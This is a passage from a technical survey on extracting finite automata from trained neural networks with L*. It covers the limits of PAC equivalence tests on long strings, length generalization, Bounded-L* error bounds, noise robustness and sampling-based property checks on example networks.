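| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 0.00003% |

Lowering ε extends the test to longer strings, but with this sampler each tenfold increase in sample size moves the boundary by only about 22 symbols. Even at ε = 10⁻⁶, the extracted automaton can still be wrong on every string of 132 or more symbols.

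The user can choose a distribution D that produces more long strings, but this only raises the length beyond which disagreements can go undetected. If the average length is μ, at most a fraction μ/n of the strings can have n or more symbols, because otherwise these strings alone would push the average above μ. That length is therefore at most μ/ε, which is 900 symbols for an average of nine and ε = 0.01. Membership queries don't reliably catch these disagreements either, since L* mostly queries short strings and some implementations cap their length.

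Every language has a DFA within ε of it. For some length L, the strings longer than L have total probability below ε under the sampling distribution. The language's strings up to length L form a finite set, which is always regular, so a DFA can accept exactly those strings and differ from the language only on longer ones. This DFA may be far too large for L* to find, but it exists even for balanced brackets, which no DFA can recognise exactly. A passed test is therefore no evidence that the network's language is regular.

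### What a bound on the number of states would add

Two DFAs can't differ only on very long strings unless at least one of them is large. If they have m and n states and differ at all, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011), in *Remarks on Separating Words*, note that this follows from the usual algorithm for minimising automata, which works by splitting groups of states:

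1. Put the states of both machines together and divide them into two groups, accepting and rejecting.
2. In round j, keep two states in the same group only if every continuation of up to j symbols leads to the same answer from both.
3. Stop when a round splits no group, because no later round will split one either.

Every round before the last adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and at most m + n at the end, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can split a group. If the two start states are still in the same group after those rounds, the machines are equivalent. Otherwise, a string of at most m + n − 2 symbols separates them.

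The bound can't be improved. In *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence*, Martens gives pairs of machines that reach it, including a pair with 8 and 9 states that read only the symbol a. Both machines reject strings of 0 and 8 a's. After that, one rejects every eighth length (16, 24, …) and the other every seventh (15, 22, …), so they first differ at 15 a's.

Testing every string up to a fixed length allows a conclusion without ε or δ. Suppose a tester runs the network on all 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols over {a, b}, and every answer matches the three-state DFA for (ab)*. Then the network's language either is (ab)* or needs a DFA with at least 18 states. The test takes about nine minutes at 1,000 strings per second.

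To rule out disagreements on longer strings, the tester would have to know how many states the network's language needs. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if a language has a DFA with at most c states, the labels of all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols identify it completely. Testing short strings would therefore be enough if the tester knew c.

### Why this rarely rescues the test

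Nobody knows such a c for a trained network. Tappler and colleagues point out that complete testing of a black box is impossible without an upper bound on its number of states. The only general bound comes from the finite precision of the hardware. Even for a modest network, it was 2³²⁰⁰ states, and the corresponding string length is also far too large to test.

For some kinds of network, no formula can use the size of the network and a DFA to compute a length such that agreement on all strings up to that length proves the two equal. If such a formula existed for RNNs with ReLU activations and exact arithmetic, checking the finitely many strings up to that length would decide whether the RNN and the DFA are equivalent, which no algorithm can do. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that a computable length limit exists exactly when equivalence is decidable.

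*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that even two-layer transformers have the same problem. The result applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except in attention, the step that combines information from different positions. The string length needed to tell two such transformers apart grows faster than any computable function of their size.

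Even when c is known and small, there can be too many strings to test. For two ten-state DFAs, the length limit is 18 symbols, which allows the 524,287 strings above over {a, b} but about 10²⁶ over the 28-symbol alphabet of the bracket experiment. For two 50-state DFAs, the limit is 98 symbols, and even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 6 × 10²⁹ strings. A random sample covers a negligible fraction of sets this large.

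### Counters with a ceiling

These limits matter because trained networks may behave differently on long strings than on short ones. One of several known reasons is that a network with limited precision can count only up to a certain number.

Imagine a network that should accept strings over {a, b} with an even number of a's. It counts the a's up to 100 and accepts if the count is even. At 100 the counter stays put, so the network accepts every string with 100 or more a's. L* first proposes the correct two-state DFA for the intended language, and this agrees with the network on every string of up to 100 symbols. The shortest disagreement is a string of 101 a's. (The smallest DFA for the network's actual language has 101 states, so this is exactly the m + n − 2 bound.)

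If the sampler ends the string with probability 0.1 before each symbol, the two-state DFA misclassifies about 1 in 1.2 billion sampled strings, so it passes the test practically every time. But on random strings of 1,000 symbols, which have about 500 a's, it is wrong half the time.

The example is invented, but transformers can recognise this language. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers with fixed precision throughout, including in attention, recognise the languages describable in a simple logic that can count only up to a threshold. That logic can express the condition "the number of a's is 0, or 2, or 4, …, or at least 100".

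The shortest string on which a network and an extracted automaton disagree can be very long. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 16, this transformer rejects every string of fewer than 65,536 symbols. The one-state DFA that rejects everything agrees with the transformer on all of those strings but is wrong about infinitely many longer ones.

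### States that drift and positions that are new

A recurrent network updates its state vector at every symbol, so a small inaccuracy can build up. Suppose a network should accept the strings that begin with a. It stores a 1 when it reads an initial a, the stored value shrinks by 1% with each further symbol, and the network accepts if the final value is above one half. It classifies every string of up to 69 symbols correctly and rejects all longer strings.

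Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) tested this kind of memory in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. They trained several types of network on 21 regular-language tasks with strings of 1 to 40 symbols, then measured accuracy on lengths 41 to 500, with 512 strings per length. In their simplest "prefix language", strings use two symbols and only the first symbol in a string decides the answer. Simple RNNs averaged 82.2% on it, and 61.4% on a version with four symbols. Pert et al. attribute such failures to early symbols passing through more update steps than late ones.

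LSTMs, which have a more stable memory, scored 100% on both versions and on 13 of the other tasks. But they scored only 60.3% on cycle navigation, a task that requires tracking a position on a small cycle and that the simple RNNs solved perfectly. It would be hard to predict from the architecture alone where a particular network will fail.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) offers a related explanation, the "unexplored states hypothesis". On long inputs, a recurrent model can reach states that never occurred during training and that it has not learned to handle. An experiment on Mamba-2, a family of recurrent language models, supports this. Training normally begins each sequence from the same initial state. Varying that state for 100 extra training steps was enough for the models to handle sequences of about 32,000 tokens. The experiment tested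 text prediction rather than string acceptance, but the mechanism would apply to both.

Transformers have no state that they update symbol by symbol, so they need another way to represent order, and many designs attach information about position or distance. A transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has then never processed position 41. Pert and colleagues compared three designs and found that the best one depended on the task. On a task called even pairs, a design that randomises positions during training scored 91.5%, and one that favours nearby symbols scored 61.1%. On modular arithmetic, the first scored 31.4% and the second 54.4%, while a transformer with no position information scored 76.0%. Unfamiliar positions can't fully explain the errors, since the transformer with no position information also made them. A transformer also applies the same number of layers however long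 the string is.

On parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's, the two designs with position information scored 49.9% on the longer strings, no better than guessing. These scores don't show whether the networks had learned parity on short strings.

A network that does well on strings moderately longer than those it was trained on may still fail on even longer ones. Yang and colleagues cite transformers that generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but write that performance "inevitably degrades at long enough lengths". Larger models do not necessarily help. In one experiment they cite, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit ones.

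All these scores compare the network with the intended language U. They matter for extraction because L* may well recover the correct small DFA from the network's outputs on short strings, in which case the network and the DFA disagree on every long string the network misclassifies.

### Agreement on strings of 1,000 symbols

A tester can check long strings directly by sampling strings of a fixed length. Weiss and colleagues did this with GRUs of three sizes, training each size on three randomly generated languages whose minimal DFAs had ten states and three symbols. The training strings had at most 26 symbols. They spent up to 30 seconds extracting an automaton from each network, then compared the two on 1,000 random strings of each of several lengths.

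| Units per layer | Length 10 | Length 50 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.96% | 99.83% | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.93% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.93% | 100% | 99.90% |

At length 1,000, almost 40 times the longest training string, these averages amount to about seven disagreements in 9,000 strings. Two groups of LSTMs in the same experiments averaged only about 93% agreement. But their agreement was just as low at length 10 as at length 1,000, so string length was not the cause. In one of these groups, the search had accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

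This is good evidence that the networks and automata agree on typical long strings. It rules out a network that goes wrong on every long input, like the one that loses 1% of its stored value per symbol. A few random strings of 1,000 symbols would expose both that network and the counter that stops at 100.

Random languages are also a fairly easy case. In an automaton with randomly chosen transitions, two runs that start in different states and read the same random string usually reach the same state within a few dozen symbols, and they remain identical from then on. A network that has the wrong state halfway through a long string is therefore likely to be right again by the end, and its answer depends mostly on the last part of the string. With parity, by contrast, a single error makes every later answer wrong until another error cancels it.

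Random strings of 1,000 symbols are very similar to one another. Over a three-symbol alphabet, nearly all of them contain each symbol between 280 and 390 times, and fewer than one in a million contains the same symbol 20 times in a row. If a network disagreed with the extracted automaton only after such a run, a test on thousands of these strings would almost certainly miss the disagreement, even though a string of just 20 a's would reveal it.

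## What can be said when no automaton passes the test

Every language has a DFA within ε of it, but L* may not reach one before the user gives up, especially if the network's language is not regular or needs a very large DFA.

Whether any automaton passes the test depends partly on ε. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs on two languages that no DFA recognises: the palindromes over {a, b}, and the strings of a's followed by equally many b's. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, L* stopped after 96 equivalence tests on the first language and 31 on the second. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, it did not finish within the five-minute limit. The DFAs it had built by then were mostly right about short words but rejected most longer ones. For the palindromes, accuracy began to fall at about 11 symbols, and running L* for longer than 50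 seconds made almost no difference.

A user who stops such a run is left with an automaton that has failed its test.

### Bounded-L*

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) introduced Bounded-L*, a version of L* that always stops. It limits the number of states and the length of membership queries.

1. Fill the observation table and make it closed and consistent, as in L*. If this requires a query longer than the limit, stop.
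2. Build the hypothesis Aᵢ and test it on rᵢ random strings.
3. If the network agrees with Aᵢ on all of them, stop.
4. If Aᵢ has more states than the limit allows, stop. Otherwise add a counterexample to the table and return to step 1.

Whatever the reason for stopping, the algorithm returns the last automaton it built. Because it checks the number of states only after building an automaton, the one it returns can slightly exceed the limit. If a query is too long, the algorithm stops before turning its unfinished table into an automaton and returns the previous hypothesis, which had failed its test. The version in Mayr's thesis returns only the automaton. The 2021 version by Mayr and colleagues, which limits only the number of states, also reports whether the automaton passed and gives a counterexample if it did not.

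A counterexample to an L* hypothesis with m states shows that any DFA for the network's language needs at least m + 1 states, provided the network answers consistently. This is because the hypothesis is the only DFA with m or fewer states that fits its table.

### Stopping by the clock

Users can also set a time limit. L* may spend most of that time repairing the table, and returning the last hypothesis would then discard all the work done since the last test. If the run never reached a test, there is no hypothesis to return.

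Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms*, build an automaton from the unfinished table by sending every transition whose target is still unknown to a rejecting state it can never leave. They also save the table so that a later run can continue from it. In one trial on a DFA with 50,000 states, this method reached 88% accuracy after 15 minutes, which ordinary L* did not reach in 25 minutes.

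They used the method in TAYSIR 2023, a competition in extracting models from neural networks. With ε = δ = 0.01, L* passed its test on six of the eleven networks in their track and returned DFAs with two to ten states and almost no errors. The other five never passed:

| Network | Equivalence tests | States in the submitted automaton | Error on validation data | Error in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
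| 1 | 9 | 38,400 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 8 | not given | 1 | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 33,700 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 18,300 | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| 11 | 0 | 16,000 | 24.9% | 2.2% |

For network 8, longer runs produced larger and less accurate automata, so Garat and colleagues submitted an automaton that rejects every string. The other four automata may be useful as predictors, but a diagram with 16,000 states is too large for a person to read. The results for networks 10 and 11 show how much the measured error depends on which strings are used.

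### Estimating the error from a failed test

A hypothesis can fail the test even when its error is below ε. At ε = δ = 0.05, the fifth test uses 130 strings, and a hypothesis with an error of 2% fails it 93% of the time. The number of disagreements is more informative than the failure alone, but counting them requires running the whole sample instead of stopping at the first disagreement.

Mayr's thesis gives an upper limit for the error when the network and the automaton disagree on k of r random strings. The limit follows from a short counting argument.

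1. Let p be the automaton's true error. If r draws contain at most k disagreements, then some group of r − k draws contains none.
2. Any particular group of r − k draws contains no disagreement with probability (1 − p)^(r − k).
3. There are C(r, k) ways to choose the group, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of r. The probability of at most k disagreements is therefore no more than C(r, k) · (1 − p)^(r − k), which is at most C(r, k) · e^(−p(r − k)).
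4. Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for p gives

ε* = (ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k).

If the true error is above ε*, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements in the sample is below δ. With k = 0, the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/r, the limit for a test without disagreements.

Mayr derives the same formula from the probability of *exactly* k disagreements, which is not quite enough, because any exact count is fairly unlikely in a large sample. With a true error of 0.3%, for example, 10,000 strings contain exactly 30 disagreements only about 7% of the time, although 30 is the expected number. A low count is evidence against a large error, so the calculation has to use the probability of k or fewer disagreements. The counting argument does this without changing the formula.

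For r = 1,000, k = 3 and δ = 0.05, C(r, k) is about 166 million and its natural logarithm is 18.9. Adding 3.0 for −ln δ and dividing by 997 gives ε* ≈ 0.022, about seven times the observed disagreement rate of 0.003.

Most of this gap comes from the formula. The exact binomial limit, which standard statistical software computes, is about 0.0077. This is the largest error at which three or fewer disagreements in 1,000 strings still have at least a 5% chance. The formula is looser because it counts the same samples many times. For instance, it counts a sample with no disagreements about 166 million times, once for each group of 997 strings in the sample.

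Larger samples do not solve this problem. Mayr notes that ε* tends to zero as r grows with k fixed, but k grows with r if the automaton has a real error. With 10,000 strings and 30 disagreements, the exact limit falls to 0.41%, whereas ε* falls only to 2.05%. At this rate of disagreement, ε* can never go much lower. An automaton with a true error of 1% would get an ε* of about 5.7% even from a very large sample, so the formula could not show that it meets a tolerance of 5%.

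One can also keep ε fixed and calculate the confidence that the failed test supports. Mayr's formula for the failure probability, C(r, k) · e^(−ε(r − k)), is uninformative when it exceeds 1. With three disagreements in 1,000 strings and ε = 0.01, it gives about 7,800. The exact probability is 1.0%, so this failed test supports the claim that the error is at most 1% with 99% confidence.

Mayr also considered a test that accepts up to k disagreements and draws more strings to compensate. With k = 3 and ε = δ = 0.05, a single test needs 384 strings by his formula and 153 by the exact calculation. He decided against it because the sample sizes took a lot of computation to find and L* might still never stop.

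### A bound for the whole run

The formula for ε* assigns the whole failure probability δ to the last test, although a run may include many tests. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) still used it. The 2021 paper by Mayr and colleagues calls the earlier analysis a kind of "forensics" on one automaton and replaces it with a theorem about any outcome of the run.

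Let n be the limit on the number of states. Each new hypothesis has at least one more state than the last, so there are at most n tests. For test i, define

φᵢ(k) = (ε · rᵢ + ln C(rᵢ, k)) / (rᵢ − k),

and let ε̃(k) be the largest of φ₁(k), …, φₙ(k). The theorem states that if Bounded-L* returns an automaton with k disagreements in its last test, and ε̃(k) is below 1, then the automaton's error is at most ε̃(k) with confidence at least 1 − δ. Angluin's sample size makes ε · rᵢ at least ln(2ⁱ/δ), so φᵢ(k) is essentially ε* with δ/2ⁱ in place of δ.

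The published proof has a gap. It shows that, for each fixed k, the run ends with exactly k disagreements and an error above ε̃(k) with probability less than δ. But the user doesn't choose k in advance, and the reported limit is wrong if this happens for any k. The proof does not show that the probabilities for all values of k add up to less than δ.

Suppose hypothesis Aᵢ has a true error of p. The limit φᵢ(k) grows with k wherever it is below 1, so the reported limit is too low only if there are at most k′ disagreements, where k′ is the largest k with φᵢ(k) < p. By the counting argument, the probability of this is at most C(rᵢ, k′) · e^(−p(rᵢ − k′)), which is below δ/2ⁱ because p > φᵢ(k′). These probabilities sum to less than δ over all tests, so the theorem holds.

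This argument also supports a stronger theorem, in which each hypothesis has its own limit φᵢ(k) instead of the largest of them all. These limits hold simultaneously for every test in the run, so a user can return to an earlier hypothesis, perhaps a smaller one, and report its limit without further correction. The exact binomial limit with δ/2ⁱ works in the same way. The table shows the alternatives for a run with ε = δ = 0.05 that ends at the tenth test with 3 disagreements in 199 strings, an observed rate of 1.5%.

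| Method | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial limit, all of δ for the last test | 3.9% |
| ε*, all of δ for the last test | 8.7% |
| Exact binomial limit with δ/2¹⁰ | 8.1% |
| φ₁₀(3) | 12.3% |
| ε̃(3), as in the theorem | 20.8% |

The last figure is so high because the maximum comes from the first test, which would have used only 74 strings. That figure would be the same even if the run had ended much later with a far larger sample.

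These limits can be loose, as the experiments in the 2021 paper show. For an LSTM trained on action sequences from a car's cruise controller, the average ε̃ was 7.3% for a requested ε of 0.01 and 22.7% for a requested ε of 0.001. A stricter ε makes each sample larger, but the number of disagreements grows with the sample size. The slower tests may also have given L* time for fewer hypotheses before the 200-second time limit.

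A fresh sample drawn after the run ends usually gives a tighter limit, as it does after a passed test, because the exact calculation can then use all of δ.

### Different automata from the same network

Mayr extracted six different automata from one LSTM (first row below). His repeated runs of Bounded-L* with ε = δ = 0.05 also gave varying results on other networks.

| LSTM trained on | Network's error on test strings | Limits | Different automata | States |
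|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known DFA, first training set | 43.0% | 10 states | 6 in 20 runs | 11 to 13 |
| The same DFA, second training set | 33.5% | Queries of 12 symbols | 11 in 20 runs | 4 to 27 |
| An online shop | 0.006% | 10 states, queries of 16 symbols | 6 | 3 to 13 |

All the runs on both networks reached their limit. The six automata from the first network had measured errors below 5%, while all eleven from the second had errors above 5%. In both experiments, the measured errors were no higher than the calculated ε*, as one would expect from such a loose bound.

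The two experiments used different limits, so they do not show that the second network is harder to describe. Runs that reach a limit of ten states end at about the same size. With a limit on query length, one long counterexample can end a run early, because L* has to query extensions of it. The timing of such counterexamples is random, which probably explains part of the range from 4 to 27 states.

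Results also varied for the nearly perfect online-shop network, so poor training isn't the only cause. All 100 runs returned the same correct DFA only for a very simple language, the strings over {a, b} that are empty or end in a. Mayr attributes the variation to three things: the network's language may not be regular, the test strings are random, and the result depends on which counterexample L* receives. Chacón and Zuluaga had earlier tried to reduce the variation by choosing counterexamples differently, but found no rule better than taking the shortest.

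Zuurmond measured how often extraction from a network returns the intended automaton. The test used a language from Weiss and colleagues in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among lowercase letters. The LSTM classified 99.57% of test strings correctly. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 119 of 200 runs returned the DFA for the intended language, and in 5 runs the DFA reproduced at least one of the network's mistakes. In an earlier run, the DFA had returned to its start state after a misplaced digit instead of rejecting the string. This error affected about 0.3% of the test strings, well within the tolerance.

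At δ = 0.01, Zuurmond found no run with this error. The smaller δ is unlikely to fully explain the improvement, because it adds only about 161 strings to each test. If about 40% of runs had missed the error before, one would expect about 30% to miss it afterwards.

This variation matters little if the automaton only has to predict the network's answers, since any automaton with a small enough error will do, but it matters much more if someone reads the diagram to learn how the network decides. In the second experiment, a reader might have received an automaton with 4 states or one with 27, depending on the random draws, and would have explained the network differently in each case. The 27-state automaton failed its test, so any DFA for this network's language needs at least 28 states. The 4-state automaton therefore leaves out at least 24 distinctions that the network makes.

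Repeating the extraction shows which features are stable. If a forbidden action leads to the same dead state in each of 20 runs, that is better evidence than a single diagram, though the sampler can still miss a rare disagreement between the network and the automata in every run.

The alternating bit protocol shows why it is important to report whether an automaton passed. Mayr's runs on that network produced a four-state automaton, which almost always passed, and a two-state one, which came only from runs that had reached the limit on query length. A user who didn't know this might well prefer the smaller automaton.

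### Networks that behave like noisy automata

A network may follow a small DFA on almost all strings and deviate from it on a few. An automaton that fails its test could then still describe the underlying DFA well. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied when this happens, using random DFAs rather than neural networks. Most of the DFAs had 20 to 60 states and 3 to 20 symbols. The researchers added noise to each DFA and gave the learner access only to the noisy version.

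The learner was Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L*, which stores its answers in a tree and adds one state per round. It used Angluin's random test with ε = δ = 0.005 and stopped after at most 250 rounds. The random words averaged 99 symbols in length. Ye and colleagues measured success by the "information gain", which is the original DFA's distance to the noisy version divided by its distance to the learned DFA. A gain above 1 means learning removed some of the noise.

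The first kind of noise flips the classification of each word with a small probability. Each flip is permanent, so repeated queries get the same answer. Ye and colleagues tested this on 50 DFAs:

| Probability of a flip | Average error of the learned DFA, compared with the original | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 |
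| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |

Learning increased the error about twelvefold at 1% noise but removed nearly all the noise at 0.1%. The result probably changes so sharply because the learner itself relies on noisy answers. A DFA with 40 states and 11 symbols has 440 transitions, and finding where they lead takes roughly 2,300 queries. About 23 of the answers are wrong at 1% noise, but only two or three at 0.1%.

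These runs rarely ended with a passed test, even when the result was excellent. After 40 rounds, a test uses 6,744 words, and at 0.1% noise even the original DFA would pass only about once in 850 attempts. The learner therefore kept adding states to account for individual flipped words, and the final automata were on average about twice as large as the originals. Ye and colleagues reduced their size by saving the hypothesis every ten rounds and returning the smallest saved one that was almost identical to the last. At 0.1% noise, the average size fell from 67 states to 45, with no loss of accuracy.

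Random changes to the letters of a word before classification had a similar effect. When this noise changed the classification of about 4% of words, the learned DFA was wrong on 21.5%. When the noise changed about 0.08%, the DFA was wrong on 0.002%.

With the third kind of noise, the noisy version also accepted every word for which a running count, with a fixed number added or subtracted for each letter, ended at zero or below. No DFA can keep such a count exactly. The gain was between 0.48 and 0.72 at every noise level, so the learned DFA was further from the original than the noisy version was. The learned DFA was also closer to the noisy version than to the original, which suggests that it had learned part of the counting rule.

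Ye and colleagues conclude that the learner removes small amounts of unstructured noise but tries to learn structured noise. They support this with a proof that, with probability 1, no computer program can list the words accepted after random flips. For any one program, the probability that the flips match its output on the first n words is at most (1 − p)ⁿ when the flip probability p is below one half. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the probability of a match on every word is zero. Since there are only countably many programs, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

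The gain also depended on D. At 0.1% noise, it averaged 2.3 when the average word length was 9 symbols, 8.9 when it was 99, 10.9 when it was 199, and 1.8 when it was 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that very short words do not distinguish languages well enough, while very long ones lead the learner to fit the noise.

It is unclear which kind of noise resembles a trained network's mistakes, and Ye and colleagues leave this to future work. A network is a program, so its mistakes cannot be random in the sense of the proof, though they may be scattered enough to look random to the learner. Mistakes that follow a rule, such as accepting every string with 100 or more a's, are more like the counting noise. Removing the noise hides the strings that the network gets wrong, so it improves extraction only if the user wants to recover the intended language U.

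## Checking one property by sampling

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the network N ever accepts a string that a particular rule forbids, such as an online purchase with an empty cart. If P is the set of strings the rule allows, a violation is a string outside P that N accepts. Such rules are one-sided, because a network that rejects every string breaks none of them. To look for strings that N wrongly rejects, the user can swap its yes and no answers and run the same check.

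### Extracting first, or learning the violations directly

One procedure extracts an automaton A from the network N and then checks A against the rule P. If P is regular, verification software can decide exactly whether A accepts a forbidden string. If A has passed its equivalence test and accepts no forbidden string, every violation is a string that N accepts and A rejects. The violations therefore all lie in the disagreement set, and their total probability under D is at most ε (with the usual failure probability δ). If A does accept a forbidden string, the network may still reject it, so the user has to run the network on that string to check.

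Mayr and colleagues proposed a more direct check in 2020 and extended it in 2021. They run L* as usual, but to learn the set of violations, meaning the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, instead of the network's language. To answer a membership query, the checker runs the network on the string, applies the rule, and returns yes only if the string is a violation. They use Bounded-L*, which always terminates and whose error bound applies to the automaton of violations.

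A non-empty automaton proves that the network breaks the rule, whereas an empty automaton that passes its test shows only that violations have probability at most ε under D. An automaton has an accepting state only if L* has recorded a 1 in the column for λ, and each 1 in the table comes from running the network on a string. The proof therefore does not depend on D, ε or δ. L* generalises, so the automaton may also accept strings that are not violations, but every string recorded with a 1 is a violation.

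A user who only wants to know whether the property holds can stop at the first 1, which marks a violation. Continuing the extraction produces an automaton that describes the violations, which may help explain the error.

The direct check also works for rules that no DFA can express, because it only applies the rule to one string at a time. The rule can be a grammar, a program or a second network. An exact comparison with such a rule is not always possible. For example, no algorithm can decide for every DFA and every context-free grammar whether the grammar generates every string the DFA accepts.

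### An empty result comes from a single random test

The direct check concentrates on violations, but it can still miss rare ones, because L* contributes almost nothing to an empty result. L* starts by querying λ and each single symbol. If none of these is a violation, its first hypothesis is the empty automaton, which goes straight to the random test. If the test finds a violation, L* adds it to the table, and every later hypothesis accepts it. An empty automaton can therefore pass only the first test of a run, so the evidence behind it consists of one random sample and a few very short strings.

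Mayr and colleagues report samples of 600 or 669 strings at ε = δ = 0.01 for rules where the check found no violation. Angluin's formula gives 530 for a first test, so their program probably numbers its tests differently. If one string in 10,000 violates a rule, a sample of 669 strings has only a 6.5% chance of including a violation.

Learning the violations directly can even miss a violation that extraction would find. Suppose a network accepts every string over {a, b, c}, and the rule forbids 20 a's in a row. If sampled strings end with probability 1/10 at each step, fewer than one in 2.8 billion breaks the rule, so the direct check almost always returns an automaton that accepts nothing. Ordinary L* queries λ, a, b and c and proposes the one-state DFA that accepts everything. Checking this DFA against the rule gives the string of 20 a's, and a fifth query, running the network on that string,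 confirms the violation. The direct check returns "no" for every string the rule allows, so L* gets no information about how the network classifies those strings.

The guarantee can also be uninformative because it would hold for any network. Violations are at most as probable as forbidden strings, so if forbidden strings have probability below ε, violations do too, whatever the network does. A user can often calculate the probability of forbidden strings before running the check.

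### What the direct check found

The 2021 experiments covered several kinds of network, with five runs for each setting. This table gives the results for rules about single networks.

| Network trained on | Rule | Result of the direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | Each braking action follows an acceleration | No violation in samples of up to 66,847 strings |
| One kind of bracket | Accept only strings from the grammar | No violation in samples of up to 239,659 strings |
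| Two kinds of bracket | Accept only strings from the grammar | A violation in one run at each setting |
| File-system logs | No message type missing from normal training logs | Violations in all runs |
| File-system logs | Message types 4 and 21 at most five times in total | No violation in samples of up to 8,295 strings |
| DNA sequences | The sequence contains a TATA box | No violation in samples of up to 105,967 strings |
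| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Violations found |
| Online shop | No two purchases in a row | Violations found |

The cruise controller is an example where extraction can raise false alarms. The network was trained on 200,000 action sequences and scored 99.91% on its test set. The rule required an acceleration before each braking action, with no braking in between. The direct check returned an empty automaton every time, in 0.004 seconds on average at ε = 0.01 and in half a second at ε = 0.0001.

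Extraction was much slower. With a limit of 200 seconds, every run at ε = 0.0001 timed out. Seven of the ten runs at ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 produced an automaton, and five of the seven automata broke the rule, but the network rejected every forbidden string that the verification software found in them. Mayr and colleagues then generated 2 million random strings for each of the five automata. The network rejected every forbidden string among them that the automaton accepted.

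This is good evidence that such shared violations are rare under D, with a probability of at most about 1.5 in a million, but it doesn't prove that there are none. Random strings may also rarely land in the set of forbidden strings that an automaton accepts. Drawing strings directly from that set, which is regular, would have tested the alarms more thoroughly.

All seven automata had exceeded the limit on the number of states, and their average error bounds were well above the requested ε, so the false alarms do not mean that extraction is unreliable when an automaton passes its test. The direct check was also fast because it did not require learning an automaton.

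**The bracket networks** show how much a failure to find violations can depend on luck. The network for one kind of bracket was trained on 500,000 strings and made no mistakes on another 50,000. The direct check found no string that the network wrongly accepted. Mayr and colleagues also tested two rules that the network was bound to break, one of which allowed only opening brackets followed by a larger number of closing ones. The check found violations of both rules in every run, within a second on average.

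The network for two kinds of bracket was 99.646% accurate, so one would expect some violations. At ε = δ = 0.005, the five runs averaged 24.5 seconds, but the longest took 122.4 seconds, which leaves about 0.03 seconds for the other four together. The reported sample sizes also fit four runs that stopped after the first test and one that found a violation. A single run would therefore most likely have found no violation, although the network does break the rule. The four runs that found no violation are consistent with the guarantee if violations have a probability below 0.5%.

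**The log classifier** is a network that predicts the next message in the logs of Hadoop, a distributed file system. It labels a log as normal if it gives the whole log a high enough probability. On 33,600 test logs, it never labelled an anomalous log as normal. But the direct check found logs that the classifier labelled as normal and that contained message types absent from the normal training logs. At ε = δ = 0.01, the check took 5.6 seconds on average to find the first such log. One resulting automaton showed that a message of such a type could be among the first two in a log labelled as normal.

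The empty result for message types 4 and 21 may be much weaker evidence. The network had learned from windows of ten messages with 29 possible types. If the test strings were also ten messages long, with all types equally likely, only about 1 in 56,000 would contain more than five messages of these two types combined. A sample of 8,295 strings would then have a 14% chance of including at least one forbidden string, and every network would satisfy the guarantee at ε = 0.001.

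**The DNA classifier** had to recognise sequences with a TATA box, a short region that marks where a cell starts to read a gene. Mayr and colleagues trained it on 16,455 human sequences of 50 letters until it classified all of them correctly, with no separate test set. The rule they checked required more A's and T's than C's and G's at six particular positions. Every attempt to extract an automaton timed out, but the direct check finished at all settings. The strictest setting, ε = δ = 0.0001, took 868 seconds and used a sample more than six times as large as the training set.

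If all four letters are equally likely, about 66% of random sequences break the rule, so the largest sample contained about 69,500 forbidden strings, and the network rejected them all. But a network that rejects every random sequence would also have passed. The check didn't test whether the network recognises sequences that have a TATA box, and random sequences may differ greatly from the human DNA it would receive in use.

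### Comparing two networks

The direct check can also compare two networks by treating any string that one accepts and the other rejects as a violation. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar and another on a smaller language contained in it. Both networks passed a check (ε = 0.001, δ = 0.0001) that they accept only strings from the fifth Tomita grammar. Comparing the two then produced a non-empty automaton, so they differ. The researchers later found that the second network rejects the empty string.

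A network can accept only strings in a language and still reject some of that language's strings, so these results are consistent. Finding this difference did not depend on luck, because L* queries λ first. The random test would almost certainly have missed the same disagreement on one particular string of 40 symbols.

### The online shop

The nearly perfect online-shop network from 2019 accepted a purchase with an empty cart, but most of the extracted automata rejected it. Mayr trained the network on 44,000 sequences of up to 16 actions and extracted the automata using Bounded-L* with ε = δ = 0.05.

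In the accepted sequence, the customer opens a session, lists the products, adds one to the cart, views the cart, empties it, lists the products twice and buys. Mayr discovered the violation only by also running the network on this sequence. With seven possible actions, a random sequence of eight matches it about once in 5.8 million draws, although other sequences may reveal the same mistake.

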